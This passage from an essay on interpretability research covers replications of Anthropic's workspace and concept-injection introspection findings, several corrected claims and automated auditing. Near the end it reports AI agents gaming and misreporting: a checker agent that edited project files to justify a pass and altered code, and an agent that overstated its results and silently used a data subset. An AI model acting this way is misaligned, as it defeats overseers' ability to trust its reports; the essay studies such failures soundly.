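The removal test did show a weak version of the pattern seen in Claude. Automatic abilities fell by 17 per cent without the J-space, against 43 per cent without the random part. Removing the J-space hurt reasoning about twice as much as automatic tasks, while removing the random part hurt automatic tasks more than reasoning. The difference was much larger in Claude, which lost nearly all its multi-step reasoning but remained fluent.

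The developer blamed the small size of the models and a simpler way of defining the J-space. Anthropic's researchers had also said they didn't know whether smaller models have an equally rich workspace. But *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that size is the whole explanation. It tested two looped models, which run the same layers several times. In Ouro, which has 2.6 billion parameters, the length of a line of text was readable mainly when the prompt asked for it, as in Claude. The other model didn't show this. In both, swapping one number for another never changed the answer in 48 attempts.

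Another outsider tested the J-lens on two small GPT-2 models and called the result a failed replication, because the logit lens predicted the next token better in 33 of 34 layers. But Anthropic had reported the same weakness in Claude and attributed it to looking for intermediate concepts instead of predictions. The J-lens also did worse than the logit lens at predicting tokens further ahead, and that result is harder to dismiss. Neither measure tests whether the lens finds the hidden steps in a model's reasoning.

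By October, *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) had examined why the method works, while leaving open whether what it finds is a workspace.

### An invited reviewer

Nanda's review was not fully independent. Anthropic requested it and supplied an advance draft, and its paper thanks Nanda for comments on earlier versions. This early access let Anthropic announce a replication on the same day as the paper.

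Sharing drafts before publication also lets critics improve the work. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues discuss whether concepts enter the J-space all at once, as global workspace theory predicts. Dehaene and Naccache noted in their first draft that Anthropic had not shown this. Anthropic then added an analysis of ambiguous inputs, in which the early layers represented the ambiguity and the later layers quickly converged on one interpretation.

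Anthropic chose the reviewers, so we can't tell from the commentaries what less sympathetic experts would have concluded. Nanda had already suspected that models have something like this workspace, and wrote that he therefore needed less evidence to believe it. But he works for a competitor and was considering the method for Google's own Gemini models, so he had a practical reason to find out whether it worked. He also published the failures. Most importantly, he tested a public model with a method that anyone can run, so readers who distrust him can check his results themselves.

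### Detecting an injected concept

Jack Lindsey, who supervised the workspace project, had earlier studied whether Claude can report on its own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first appeared in 2025), Lindsey told a model that somebody might inject a "thought" into it. Lindsey then added the direction for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the model's activations and asked the model what it noticed. In control trials, Lindsey added nothing.

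A trial counted as a success if the model reported an injection and named the right concept, both before its own words could give the concept away, and stayed coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and layer, with almost no false alarms. Lindsey warned that the models might have made up the rest of what they said about the experience.

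A "yes" is weak evidence on its own, because disturbing a model's activations may make it more likely to say "yes" to anything. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) checks for this by repeating the injection and asking questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) includes a version where the model answers 1 or 2, so that a general push towards "yes" affects the reply less directly.

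### Why 400 trials are fewer than they seem

An independent researcher tried Lindsey's test on Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models, and found no successes in 400 trials. Claude succeeded in 20 per cent of trials at its best setting. If Llama had the same chance in every trial, 400 failures would be practically impossible, but most of the trials may have used settings at which no model would succeed.

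The researcher ran 20 trials for each combination of two concepts, five injection strengths and two versions of the prompt. Weak injections left Llama's writing coherent, but the concept didn't appear in it. Strong ones made Llama repeat the concept in gibberish. Any strength that worked would have to lie in a narrow range between the two, so only the trials in that range are a real test.

Suppose that only one combination had the right setting. A true success rate of 20 per cent would give no successes in its 20 trials with probability 0.8^20, or about 1.2 per cent. The result is therefore good evidence against Claude's success rate at that setting, but poor evidence against a lower one:

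| True success rate | Chance of 0 in 20 | Chance of 0 in 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% | Practically zero |
| 5% | 36% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 82% | 1.8% |

Another limitation is that the Llama test used only two concepts, while Lindsey used 50. Suppose that one concept in five always works in Llama and the others never do. The average success rate would be 20 per cent, but a test of two randomly chosen concepts would have a 64 per cent chance of including none that work, however many trials were run. The two concepts tested had worked in Claude, but the ones that work best could differ between models.

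The researcher also tried three other layers and a finer range of strengths, and still found no successes. This makes it less likely that they missed a working setting, but testing only two concepts is still a limitation.

### Why Claude and Llama might differ

The simplest explanation is that Llama lacks the ability. The researcher tentatively favoured the explanation that Anthropic trained Claude in a way that produces it, but Opus may instead be larger or more capable. Anthropic doesn't disclose its size. The failure could also be technical, because the researcher stored Llama's weights at reduced precision to save memory and used different injection software from Anthropic's. Michaelov and colleagues list reduced precision among the details that can change a model's behaviour and make results hard to reproduce.

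Llama might also register the injection without reporting it. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar and colleagues found some features that carry evidence of an injection and others that act as gates, controlling whether that evidence reaches the answer. Suppressing the gates made detection more common. The paper also cites a 2025 replication in which Vogel found signs of detection in a 32-billion-parameter open-weight Qwen model.

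Lederman and Mahowald's results make it hard to argue that only Claude can detect injected concepts. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), they injected 821 concepts into a Qwen model and a Llama model. Both often detected the injection and sometimes named the right concept, and neither gave a false alarm in 80 control trials combined. But they often named the wrong concept, and apples were a common guess. A model may therefore notice that something has changed without being able to tell what. Such a trial would fail Lindsey's criteria, which may explain part of the difference between these results and the zero for Llama 3.1 405B.

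The workspace paper suggests a way to investigate further. It splits each concept's direction into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6 to 7 per cent of the direction's variance, and the remainder. Claude was then asked to think of an item and name it. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder. The injection test showed a similar pattern.

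Outsiders could build a J-lens for Llama 3.1 405B and use the lens's word directions to inject concepts into the model. If Llama then named the concepts, the earlier failure probably came from how the researcher injected them. If Llama still failed across many concepts, it would be more likely that the model lacks the ability to name injected concepts.

### What a failure on another model refutes

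A result from a closed model can support a claim about that model or a general claim about language models. A fair test on Llama could refute the general claim that large trained models can identify injected concepts, but not the narrower claim that Claude Opus 4.1 can. If the developer falls back on the narrower claim every time the general one fails a test, outsiders have no way to prove the developer wrong.

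How much a failed replication should lower a reader's confidence depends on how similar the two models are. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader is 70 per cent confident in a finding about Claude, and that a similar open model would show the same effect 60 per cent of the time if the finding is right and 10 per cent of the time if it is wrong. A successful replication should raise the reader's confidence to 93 per cent, and a failure should lower it to 51 per cent. If the open model is so different that it would show the effect only 20 per cent of the time when the finding is right, a failure should lower confidence only to 67 per cent. Outsiders can't estimate the real numbers well, because they don't know how Anthropic built Claude.

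Michaelov and colleagues argue that findings apply reliably only to the model versions tested. They accept closed models as existence proofs, meaning evidence that some system can do a task, because anyone can see the output. An internal mechanism like the J-space isn't visible in the output, but a successful replication on Qwen gives outsiders an existence proof they can check. It shows that at least one language model has the structure, even if Anthropic was wrong about Claude.

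Open weights may not be enough to explain why two models differ. To test whether training produces introspection, researchers would want to compare versions of one model that were trained differently. They could do this with a fully open model, but they still couldn't reproduce Anthropic's training of Claude.

The range of open models in use is also narrower than it looks. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined scientific papers that used a single family of open-weight models. In 2026, 61 per cent of these papers used Chinese models, and 83 per cent of those used Qwen, or about half of the total. Nanda, the developer of JLence, Vogel, and Lederman and Mahowald all used Qwen models. An unusual feature of Qwen could therefore affect several seemingly separate replications.

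## Published claims that other researchers corrected

Researchers have revised or overturned several well-known interpretability findings, usually by running a new test on a public model. Some corrections came from outsiders, and others from the original authors or their colleagues.

### Saliency maps that ignored the model

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that mattered most to a model's decision. If a network labels a photograph as a junco, a small bird, the map should highlight the pixels that led to that answer. By 2018, researchers had many ways to draw such maps and often judged them by eye, so a map that outlined the bird looked right.

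In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the model at all. They took Inception v3, an image model that anyone could download with Google's TensorFlow software, and replaced its trained weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output, until nothing it had learned remained. They redrew the maps after each step, expecting them to change greatly if the method that produced them explained what the network had learned.

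Plain gradient maps, which measure how much the score for "junco" would change if each pixel changed slightly, did look different when the network was randomized. Guided backpropagation, a 2014 method that gives crisper pictures by discarding negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same maps however much of the network was random. A related method, Guided GradCAM, failed in the same way. Someone using either method to debug a model could have seen a convincing picture whether or not the model worked.

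The team also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of each handwritten digit as evidence for the answer.

Some popular methods gave mixed results because they multiply the gradient by the image. If four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the trained network's gradients are 3, −1, 2 and −2, the map is 0, 0, 2 and −2. With random gradients of 1, 4, −2 and 1, it becomes 0, 0, −2 and 1. Both maps are blank where the image is dark, so they look alike if you ignore the signs. Adebayo and colleagues found this pattern in Inception v3. The outline of the bird in the image stayed visible through several rounds of randomisation, but the correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost immediately. An edge detector, which uses no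 model, also produced pictures much like the maps that failed.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test's result depends on the task. The researchers put more than one object in each image and trained the model to label only one of them. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object, and it passed the test because its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. If an image contains a single object on a blank background, a map has little else to highlight, so similar maps are weaker evidence that the method ignores the model. These results made the case against guided backpropagation less general, but they did not undermine the warning against judging maps by eye.

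Most of the original team worked at Google, and one of them, Been Kim, had helped develop SmoothGrad, another of the methods they tested.

### A game board in the wrong colours

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They didn't give it the rules or tell it there was a board, but it learned to produce legal moves almost every time. They then trained probes to read each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Linear probes, which look for a single direction, got about 20 per cent of squares wrong, while probes with an extra layer got less than 2 per cent wrong. The model therefore seemed to keep track of the board, but not as directions in its activations.

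This was awkward for interpretability, because steering and many probes assume that concepts correspond to directions. Nanda found the reason in March 2023, five months after the paper appeared, and first published it as a blog post. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then gave a fuller account. The model predicts moves for both players, so at each turn it has to track which discs belong to the player about to move. It stores each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty".

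For an occupied square, the two ways of coding are related by

colour = owner × player

where colour is +1 for black and −1 for white, owner is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and player is +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Suppose the model stores owner along a direction. A high value means "black" on one turn and "white" on the next, so no fixed direction gives the colour. A probe with an extra layer can learn the multiplication. Empty squares are the same under both codings, which helps explain why the linear probes still got most squares right.

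*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the accuracy of linear probes with the new labels rises from 90.8 per cent at the first layer to 99.5 per cent by the sixth of eight. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg could also control the model's moves by adding and subtracting linear probe directions, which is stronger evidence than the probes alone.

This work strengthened the original claim that the model represents the board. Wattenberg worked on both papers, and the later one thanks the original team for releasing its work, which made the new research possible. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the test to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, and concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board.

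The Othello board is represented linearly, and some people concluded that models represent concepts in general as directions, which the Othello finding alone doesn't show. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives reasons to doubt the general claim. If a direction stands for one concept, adding more of it should only make that concept stronger. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that made common language models do a different task at each of four strengths. He also found two vectors that each steered towards their own task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. Hewitt searched for such vectors, so they don't show how often models behave this way by themselves.

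### Where a fact seems to be stored

In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues described causal tracing, a method for locating facts in a language model. A model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researchers added noise to the activations for "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", then restored the original activations at one layer and token at a time. If restoring the activations at one location brought "Seattle" back, that location carried the fact. Restoration had the strongest effect in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

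They then built ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one layer in that region so that the model gives a new answer. ROME worked well, which seemed to support the localization results it was based on.

Eleven months later, Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal, Been Kim and Asma Ghandeharioun tested that link in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They used GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, and the test set that Meng and colleagues had published. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at different layers and tried editing the fact at those layers. If tracing finds the place to edit, facts with a stronger tracing effect at a layer should be easier to edit at that layer.

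They found almost no relationship between where tracing located a fact and where editing it worked best. For ROME, the choice of layer alone explained about 95 per cent of the variation in editing success, because some layers are better places to edit nearly any fact. Knowing where tracing had located the fact added almost nothing. The team then designed editing tasks that resembled tracing more closely, but even in the most favourable one, tracing explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation.

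The residual stream probably explains this. Suppose layer 6 adds "Seattle" to the stream with a strength of 4. An editor could change layer 6 to add "Paris" instead, or leave layer 6 alone and make layer 9 add "Paris" with a strength of 8. Both edits change the answer, but only the first changes the layer that supplied the original fact.

Causal tracing still gives evidence about which activations carry information to the answer, and ROME still edits facts. The mistake was inferring from causal tracing where to edit. This matters to anyone who hopes to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by finding where it is and deleting it there.

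### Two accounts of one small network

The three papers on group composition that Nanda described to 80,000 Hours concern a much simpler system, a network with just one hidden layer. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two of these rearrangements and has to name the one that has the same effect as doing both. There are only 14,400 possible pairs, so a researcher can check every answer.

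Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the matrices and compares the product with every possible answer:

score(c) = trace(M(a) · M(b) · M(c)⁻¹)

M(a) and M(b) are the matrices for the two inputs, M(c) is the matrix for a candidate answer, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With the most familiar matrices for this problem, which are five by five, the trace is the number of objects that end up where they started. If c is correct, its inverse undoes the other two rearrangements and the trace is 5. A wrong candidate leaves at most three objects in place, so the correct one always gives the highest trace.

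Ten months later, Dashiell Stander and colleagues reported a different procedure in networks trained on the same problem, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). They found neurons that sort rearrangements into sets called cosets. One coset contains the 24 rearrangements that move object 1 to position 3. If the first input is in this coset and the second input moves whatever is in position 3 to position 2, the answer must move object 1 to position 2. That cuts the possible answers from 120 to 24, and a few more facts of this kind leave only one.

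Both teams had examined the weights and tested their accounts by changing parts of the network. But the matrices and the cosets describe the same mathematics, so evidence for one procedure can easily look like evidence for the other. Stander and colleagues presented the disagreement as a warning that this kind of research is hard to do reliably.

In October 2024 Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues partly combined the two earlier accounts in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. They found structure that both earlier papers had missed. They also applied a stricter test, that an explanation which captures how a network works should allow a proof that the network is accurate without running every pair. The proof based on their explanation was about three times as fast as checking all the pairs, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per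 cent of the networks they trained. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee.

The broad idea that these networks exploit the mathematics of the problem still holds, but the original step-by-step account does not. The newest account gives a strong guarantee for fewer than half of the networks. It took three teams 20 months to get this far with a network of one hidden layer, which is a reason for caution about similar explanations of large language models.

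### Sparse autoencoders and their controls

Much of the enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders came from how easy their features are to describe. Researchers often measure this automatically. One language model describes a feature based on text that activates it, and another uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. Accurate predictions give the feature a high interpretability score.

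In January 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues tested these scores much as Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps, by training autoencoders on language models with random weights. Across several model sizes and layers, the features scored about as well as features from trained models. The usual measures of how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations were also similar.

A random network can't have learned any concepts, but text has its own structure. The token "dog" produces a recognisable pattern of activations in a random network whenever it appears, so an autoencoder can find a "dog" feature there. Heap and colleagues accepted that some features from trained models clearly reflect learned computation. They objected to average scores, which often can't distinguish those features from ones that come from the structure of the data.

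A different problem affected crosscoders, which Anthropic introduced in October 2024. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, such as a model before and after a developer turns it into a chatbot. Each feature has a direction in each model. If a feature's direction in the original model has almost zero length, the feature appears to be new in the chatbot, and researchers can use it to study what the extra training added.

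Six months later Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues showed that many of these "new" features were artefacts. The training penalises the length of the directions, and a simplified version of the calculation shows what goes wrong. Let s be the true strength of a concept in one model and d the length that the crosscoder gives it. Training minimises

(s − d)² + λ·d

where λ is the size of the penalty. The best value of d is s − λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. With a penalty of 1, a concept with strength 3 in the chatbot gets a length of 2.5. If its strength in the original model is 0.4, it gets a length of zero there, and a concept that both models use appears to exist only in the chatbot. The crosscoder could also split a shared concept into two features and assign one to each model.

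Minder, Dumas and colleagues found both faults in a crosscoder trained on the original and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, both of which Google had released. They replaced the penalty with a limit on how many features could be active, which removed most of the artefacts. With the improved crosscoder, they still found features specific to the chat version, including some for refusing requests and recognising false information. Anthropic's researchers had independently reported in February 2025 that features exclusive to one model tended to mix several meanings, and had proposed a change to the training.

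Google DeepMind's interpretability team released Gemma Scope, a suite of sparse autoencoders, in July 2024. In March 2025 it published a damaging result about its own research programme. It had tried to use sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training data. A simple linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, while probes that used autoencoder features did worse, particularly on the unfamiliar requests. The team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

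*Methodological disaster zone* reports that autoencoders also did worse than even simple methods on the AxBench benchmark. Autoencoders can still suggest concepts that nobody had thought to probe for.

### The dispute over superposition

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders largely because of a theory about neurons. One of the people who produced the original evidence for that theory now thinks the evidence was misread.

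These neurons are in the MLP, the part of each layer that processes one token at a time, and in the equivalent parts of image models. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to things that seem unrelated. In 2020, for example, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1, an early Google image model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

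The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with others. A plane can hold only two directions at right angles, but it can hold five spaced 72 degrees apart. Reading one of the five also picks up about 31 per cent (the cosine of 72 degrees) of the signal from each neighbour. This interference does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together. Two concepts that each appear independently in 1 per cent of inputs will appear together in only one input in 10,000.

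A September 2022 paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread studied superposition in small artificial networks and noted that neurons with one clean meaning seemed rare in large language models. If superposition scatters unrelated concepts across neurons, researchers have to separate those concepts before they can study anything else. For a paper in the same thread the following year, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer language model, assuming that its MLP probably held more features than neurons.

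Superposition and polysemantic neurons are different things. A commenter on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* pointed out that a neuron may represent a single concept that people don't recognise. Somebody who had never studied thermodynamics might look at a neuron that tracks entropy and see only unrelated examples.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He re-examined a circuit that he and Olah had found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They had thought the network stored the car feature there for later neurons to recover, but he now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. It was the only such circuit they had published, and he knows of no other.

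He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary design improvements from later years, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 per cent. When he made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, and did not start combining unrelated things.

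Instead of superposition, he proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and later comes to detect related ones as well. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would find the combination arbitrary.

Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. Roughly 90 per cent of these sides had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. Better tools, different models and the definition of "one job" account for some of the change. Cammarata warns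 that the percentages depend on how much weight researchers give to weak activations and which concepts they group together.

That flexibility is a weakness in the argument. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report by *MIT Technology Review*, says he now reads the cat-and-car neuron as a detector for a V shape that cats and cars share. But a determined reader can find something in common between almost any two things. The retrained network also shows that an improved InceptionV1 is easy to read, but this doesn't quite show that the original wasn't tangled. Cammarata retrained the original design too, and says that even its least readable neurons had grown into neighbouring concepts. However, Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, had applied sparse autoencoders to the model's early layers. The autoencoders split some polysemantic neurons into features with clearer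 meanings, and revealed curve detectors that nobody had seen by looking at single neurons.

A description of a neuron is more convincing if it predicts what the neuron will do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions this way in November on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that a router sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a separate model used the description to predict when the neuron would fire. The predicting model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because few random passages mention, say, Colorado. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values that a model had guessed from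 the description. This recovered 73 per cent of the performance that could be restored after removing the neuron.

They also found that few neurons matter at any one time. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert neuron activations raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by only 2.9 per cent. They still call some neurons genuinely polysemantic, and their descriptions of neurons work best for strong activations.

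Before the end of the month, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested the last result on 23 open models. It allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and counted the neurons each model had to keep. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, single-MLP models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

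Goodfire had also left one part of its model untouched, a shared expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12 per cent. These figures make the sparsity result less impressive but don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai has promised to test separately.

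Other groups found more support for neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026), published before Cammarata's essay, reported that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with autoencoder features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, used the J-lens that Anthropic had published in July to examine what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B looks polysemantic from its inputs, because it responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but it adds "John" in both cases.

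A neuron that adds unrelated concepts at different times would pass this test, so the result doesn't rule out every form of mixing. Facts also remained spread across many neurons, though most of those neurons represented related concepts.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need to compress information is greater. Linsefors doesn't expect it in the MLP, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons, and the 2022 theory could still explain why the residual stream is hard to read.

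According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Christopher Potts considered it little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. He also thought it stretched the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Even with a list of what each neuron does, people may be unable to say what hundreds of thousands of them do together. Cammarata accepts that the role of combinations of neurons is an open question, and has said that some readers took his claims too far.

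testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalled that the field set out to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations. A neuron's description depends on the text that researchers used to write it, so it may fail on the unusual inputs that matter most for safety.

Goodfire sells interpretability, so it benefits from good news about the field. But it named the open-weight models it had studied, which allowed inneratom-ai to publish a test 18 days after the technical paper. The original claim about InceptionV1 went uncorrected for more than six years, even though the model was public throughout. Open release made the correction possible, but someone still had to doubt a famous example enough to recheck it.

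### Who made the corrections

Been Kim worked on the corrections to both saliency maps and fact editing, and Nanda worked on those to Othello-GPT and crosscoders as well as on Google DeepMind's negative results. A restricted network that included both of them might have caught many of the same errors. It would have been less likely to include Stander, Heap or inneratom-ai, who were not obvious choices as reviewers. The list also leaves out errors that nobody has found, so the times in the table are weak evidence of how quickly the field corrects a typical error.

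| Claim | Who corrected it | Time after the original | What made the correction possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation explains a model's decisions | Adebayo and colleagues, mostly at Google | Almost 4 years | Public Inception v3 weights and open-source saliency code |
| Othello-GPT's board is non-linear | Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, one of them an original author | 5 months | The original team's open-source release |
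| Tracing a fact shows where to edit it | Hase and colleagues | 11 months | Public test set and GPT-J weights |
| Small networks multiply matrices to combine rearrangements | Stander and colleagues, then Wu and colleagues | 10 months, then 10 more | A published method and networks small enough to retrain |
| High scores show that autoencoders find learned features | Heap and colleagues | 15 months | Open models and a public scoring tool |
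| Crosscoders identify features new to a chatbot | Minder, Dumas and colleagues, with earlier changes by Anthropic | 6 months | A published method and both versions of Gemma 2 2B |
| Autoencoder features are useful for detecting harmful requests | Google DeepMind, testing its own approach | 8 months after Gemma Scope | In-house research, which the team chose to publish |
| Neurons combine unrelated concepts (disputed) | Cammarata, an original author, and others | 6½ years | InceptionV1's published design and open-weight Qwen models |

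## How much published interpretability work is checked

Publication lets outsiders check a result, but it is nobody's job to do so. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, whose author was raising money for a replication team, said that nobody had tried to review and verify empirical AI safety papers systematically.

Peer review does not replace independent checks of published work. The first two accounts of how a small network combines rearrangements both passed peer review, although they contradicted each other. Michael Lan and colleagues use this pair as their main example in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, published in July 2026 at ACL, a leading language technology conference. They argue that the field has no agreed way to audit an experiment and nowhere to keep the results of audits. Someone who reruns a paper's experiments and finds a small error may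 mention it on a chat server, in a social media thread or in a private email, where later readers are unlikely to see it.

Lan and colleagues want a public platform where anyone can post a replication, a failed attempt or a half-finished result, and others can comment on it or continue it at any time. Advice that proved useful there would become shared guidelines, such as trying a method on a randomised model or testing it on examples not picked by hand. Biologists have had a similar standard since 2001 for what a paper must report about experiments that measure gene activity.

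The platform would also trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. For example, a method for deleting dangerous knowledge might edit whichever layer causal tracing identifies. Once Hase and colleagues had shown that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, the platform would mark the method as doubtful and alert its followers. In a simple version of the calculation, if a claim needs three independent assumptions, each 90 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all three are right is 73 per cent. If new evidence cuts one of them to 20 per cent, that chance falls to 16 per cent. Somebody has to record these dependencies first, because an ordinary citation doesn't show which result the citing paper relied on. Lan and colleagues suggest that AI agents record them and people verify the records.

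The platform's proposers expect some researchers to object that standards would discourage unusual work, and they suggest keeping the guidelines minimal and open to revision. A bigger difficulty is that the platform needs active users, and it had none when they published the proposal.

### Rerunning 30 projects

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an automatic checker based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They gave it 30 interpretability projects. People wrote ten of them, including ROME, the fact-editing method. AI agents produced the other twenty, of which ten tried to replicate known results and ten studied open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

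The checker compares each project's plan, code and conclusions. A fresh session then repeats the experiment from the plan and code without seeing the report, so that it can't copy the answers. Another agent compares the new results with the original ones. The checker also tries the finding on new inputs or another model. It answers a list of pass-or-fail questions in three separate runs, and a project passes a question only if it passes in all three.

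More than 90 per cent of the projects failed at least one question about reproducibility. On average, the human-written projects passed 78.9 per cent of all the questions, the agents' replications 75.0 per cent and their open-ended studies 75.7 per cent. The groups differed more on whether they reported uncertainty, for example with error bars. Six of the ten human-written projects passed that question, and none of the agents' projects did.

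The 90 per cent figure sounds worse than it is. The checklist has up to 11 reproducibility questions, and a project with an independent 79 per cent chance of passing each of 11 questions would have a 93 per cent chance of failing at least one. One question is whether any code is redundant, which doesn't make a result wrong, and the human judges usually disagreed with the checker about it. The rule about three runs is also strict, because a project that passes a question in 90 per cent of runs will pass all three only 73 per cent of the time.

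Many failures came from missing packages, incompatible software versions and mismatched array sizes, and the agents often fixed these later in the same project. Others were more serious. One human-written project, on erasing concepts from models, lacked the code for two experiments whose results appear in the paper. In another, a notebook wouldn't open because of a missing bracket. An AI agent wrote that its results "strongly" supported its hypothesis about a circuit (a set of components thought to perform a task), although the circuit had scored −4.2 per cent of the baseline.

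A subtler error came from an agent studying how a model predicts acronyms, such as "CEO" from "Chief Executive Officer". Its report gave a correlation of 0.66 for the circuit, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The agent's code had used only the first 20 examples, which its report didn't mention, while MechEvalAgent used the full dataset, as instructed. The corrected figure supported the agent's claim more strongly, and the human judge hadn't noticed anything wrong.

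Nobody could have found that error from the report alone. When Bai and colleagues limited the checker to reading the report, or to reading the code without running it, its agreement with human judges fell from more than 80 per cent to about 45 per cent. This is good evidence for releasing working code with a paper.

The human judges found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and 51 others, for a total of 118. If the two searches were independent, a standard estimate of the total number of problems is 87 × 118 / 67, or about 153, which leaves about 15 that neither found. The true number is probably higher, because problems that are hard for the judges to spot are often hard for MechEvalAgent too. The judges were three of the paper's own authors, and each project had only one judge.

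Human evaluations took 2.2 hours on average. MechEvalAgent usually needed less than 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a human-written one. But in early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, and it occasionally altered code it was supposed to copy exactly.

### When the numbers are right and the explanation is wrong

Even a successful rerun can leave a wrong explanation standing. Suppose a model records a city's continent in a number x, which is 1 for Europe and −1 for Asia, but no later layer reads x. A second number, y, would push the answer towards "Asia" if it were negative, but it is 0 for every city. The model works out the continent somewhere else. A researcher who doesn't know this chooses the direction that combines x and y equally, and copies its value from Tokyo into Paris. The pair (x, y) for Paris changes as follows:

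(1, 0) → (0, −1)

The edit changes the answer to "Asia" only because it gives y a value that y never normally has, so the result is misleading evidence that the direction carries the continent. Anyone who reruns the code will get the same result. Copying x alone, or y alone, would have exposed the mistake by leaving the answer unchanged.

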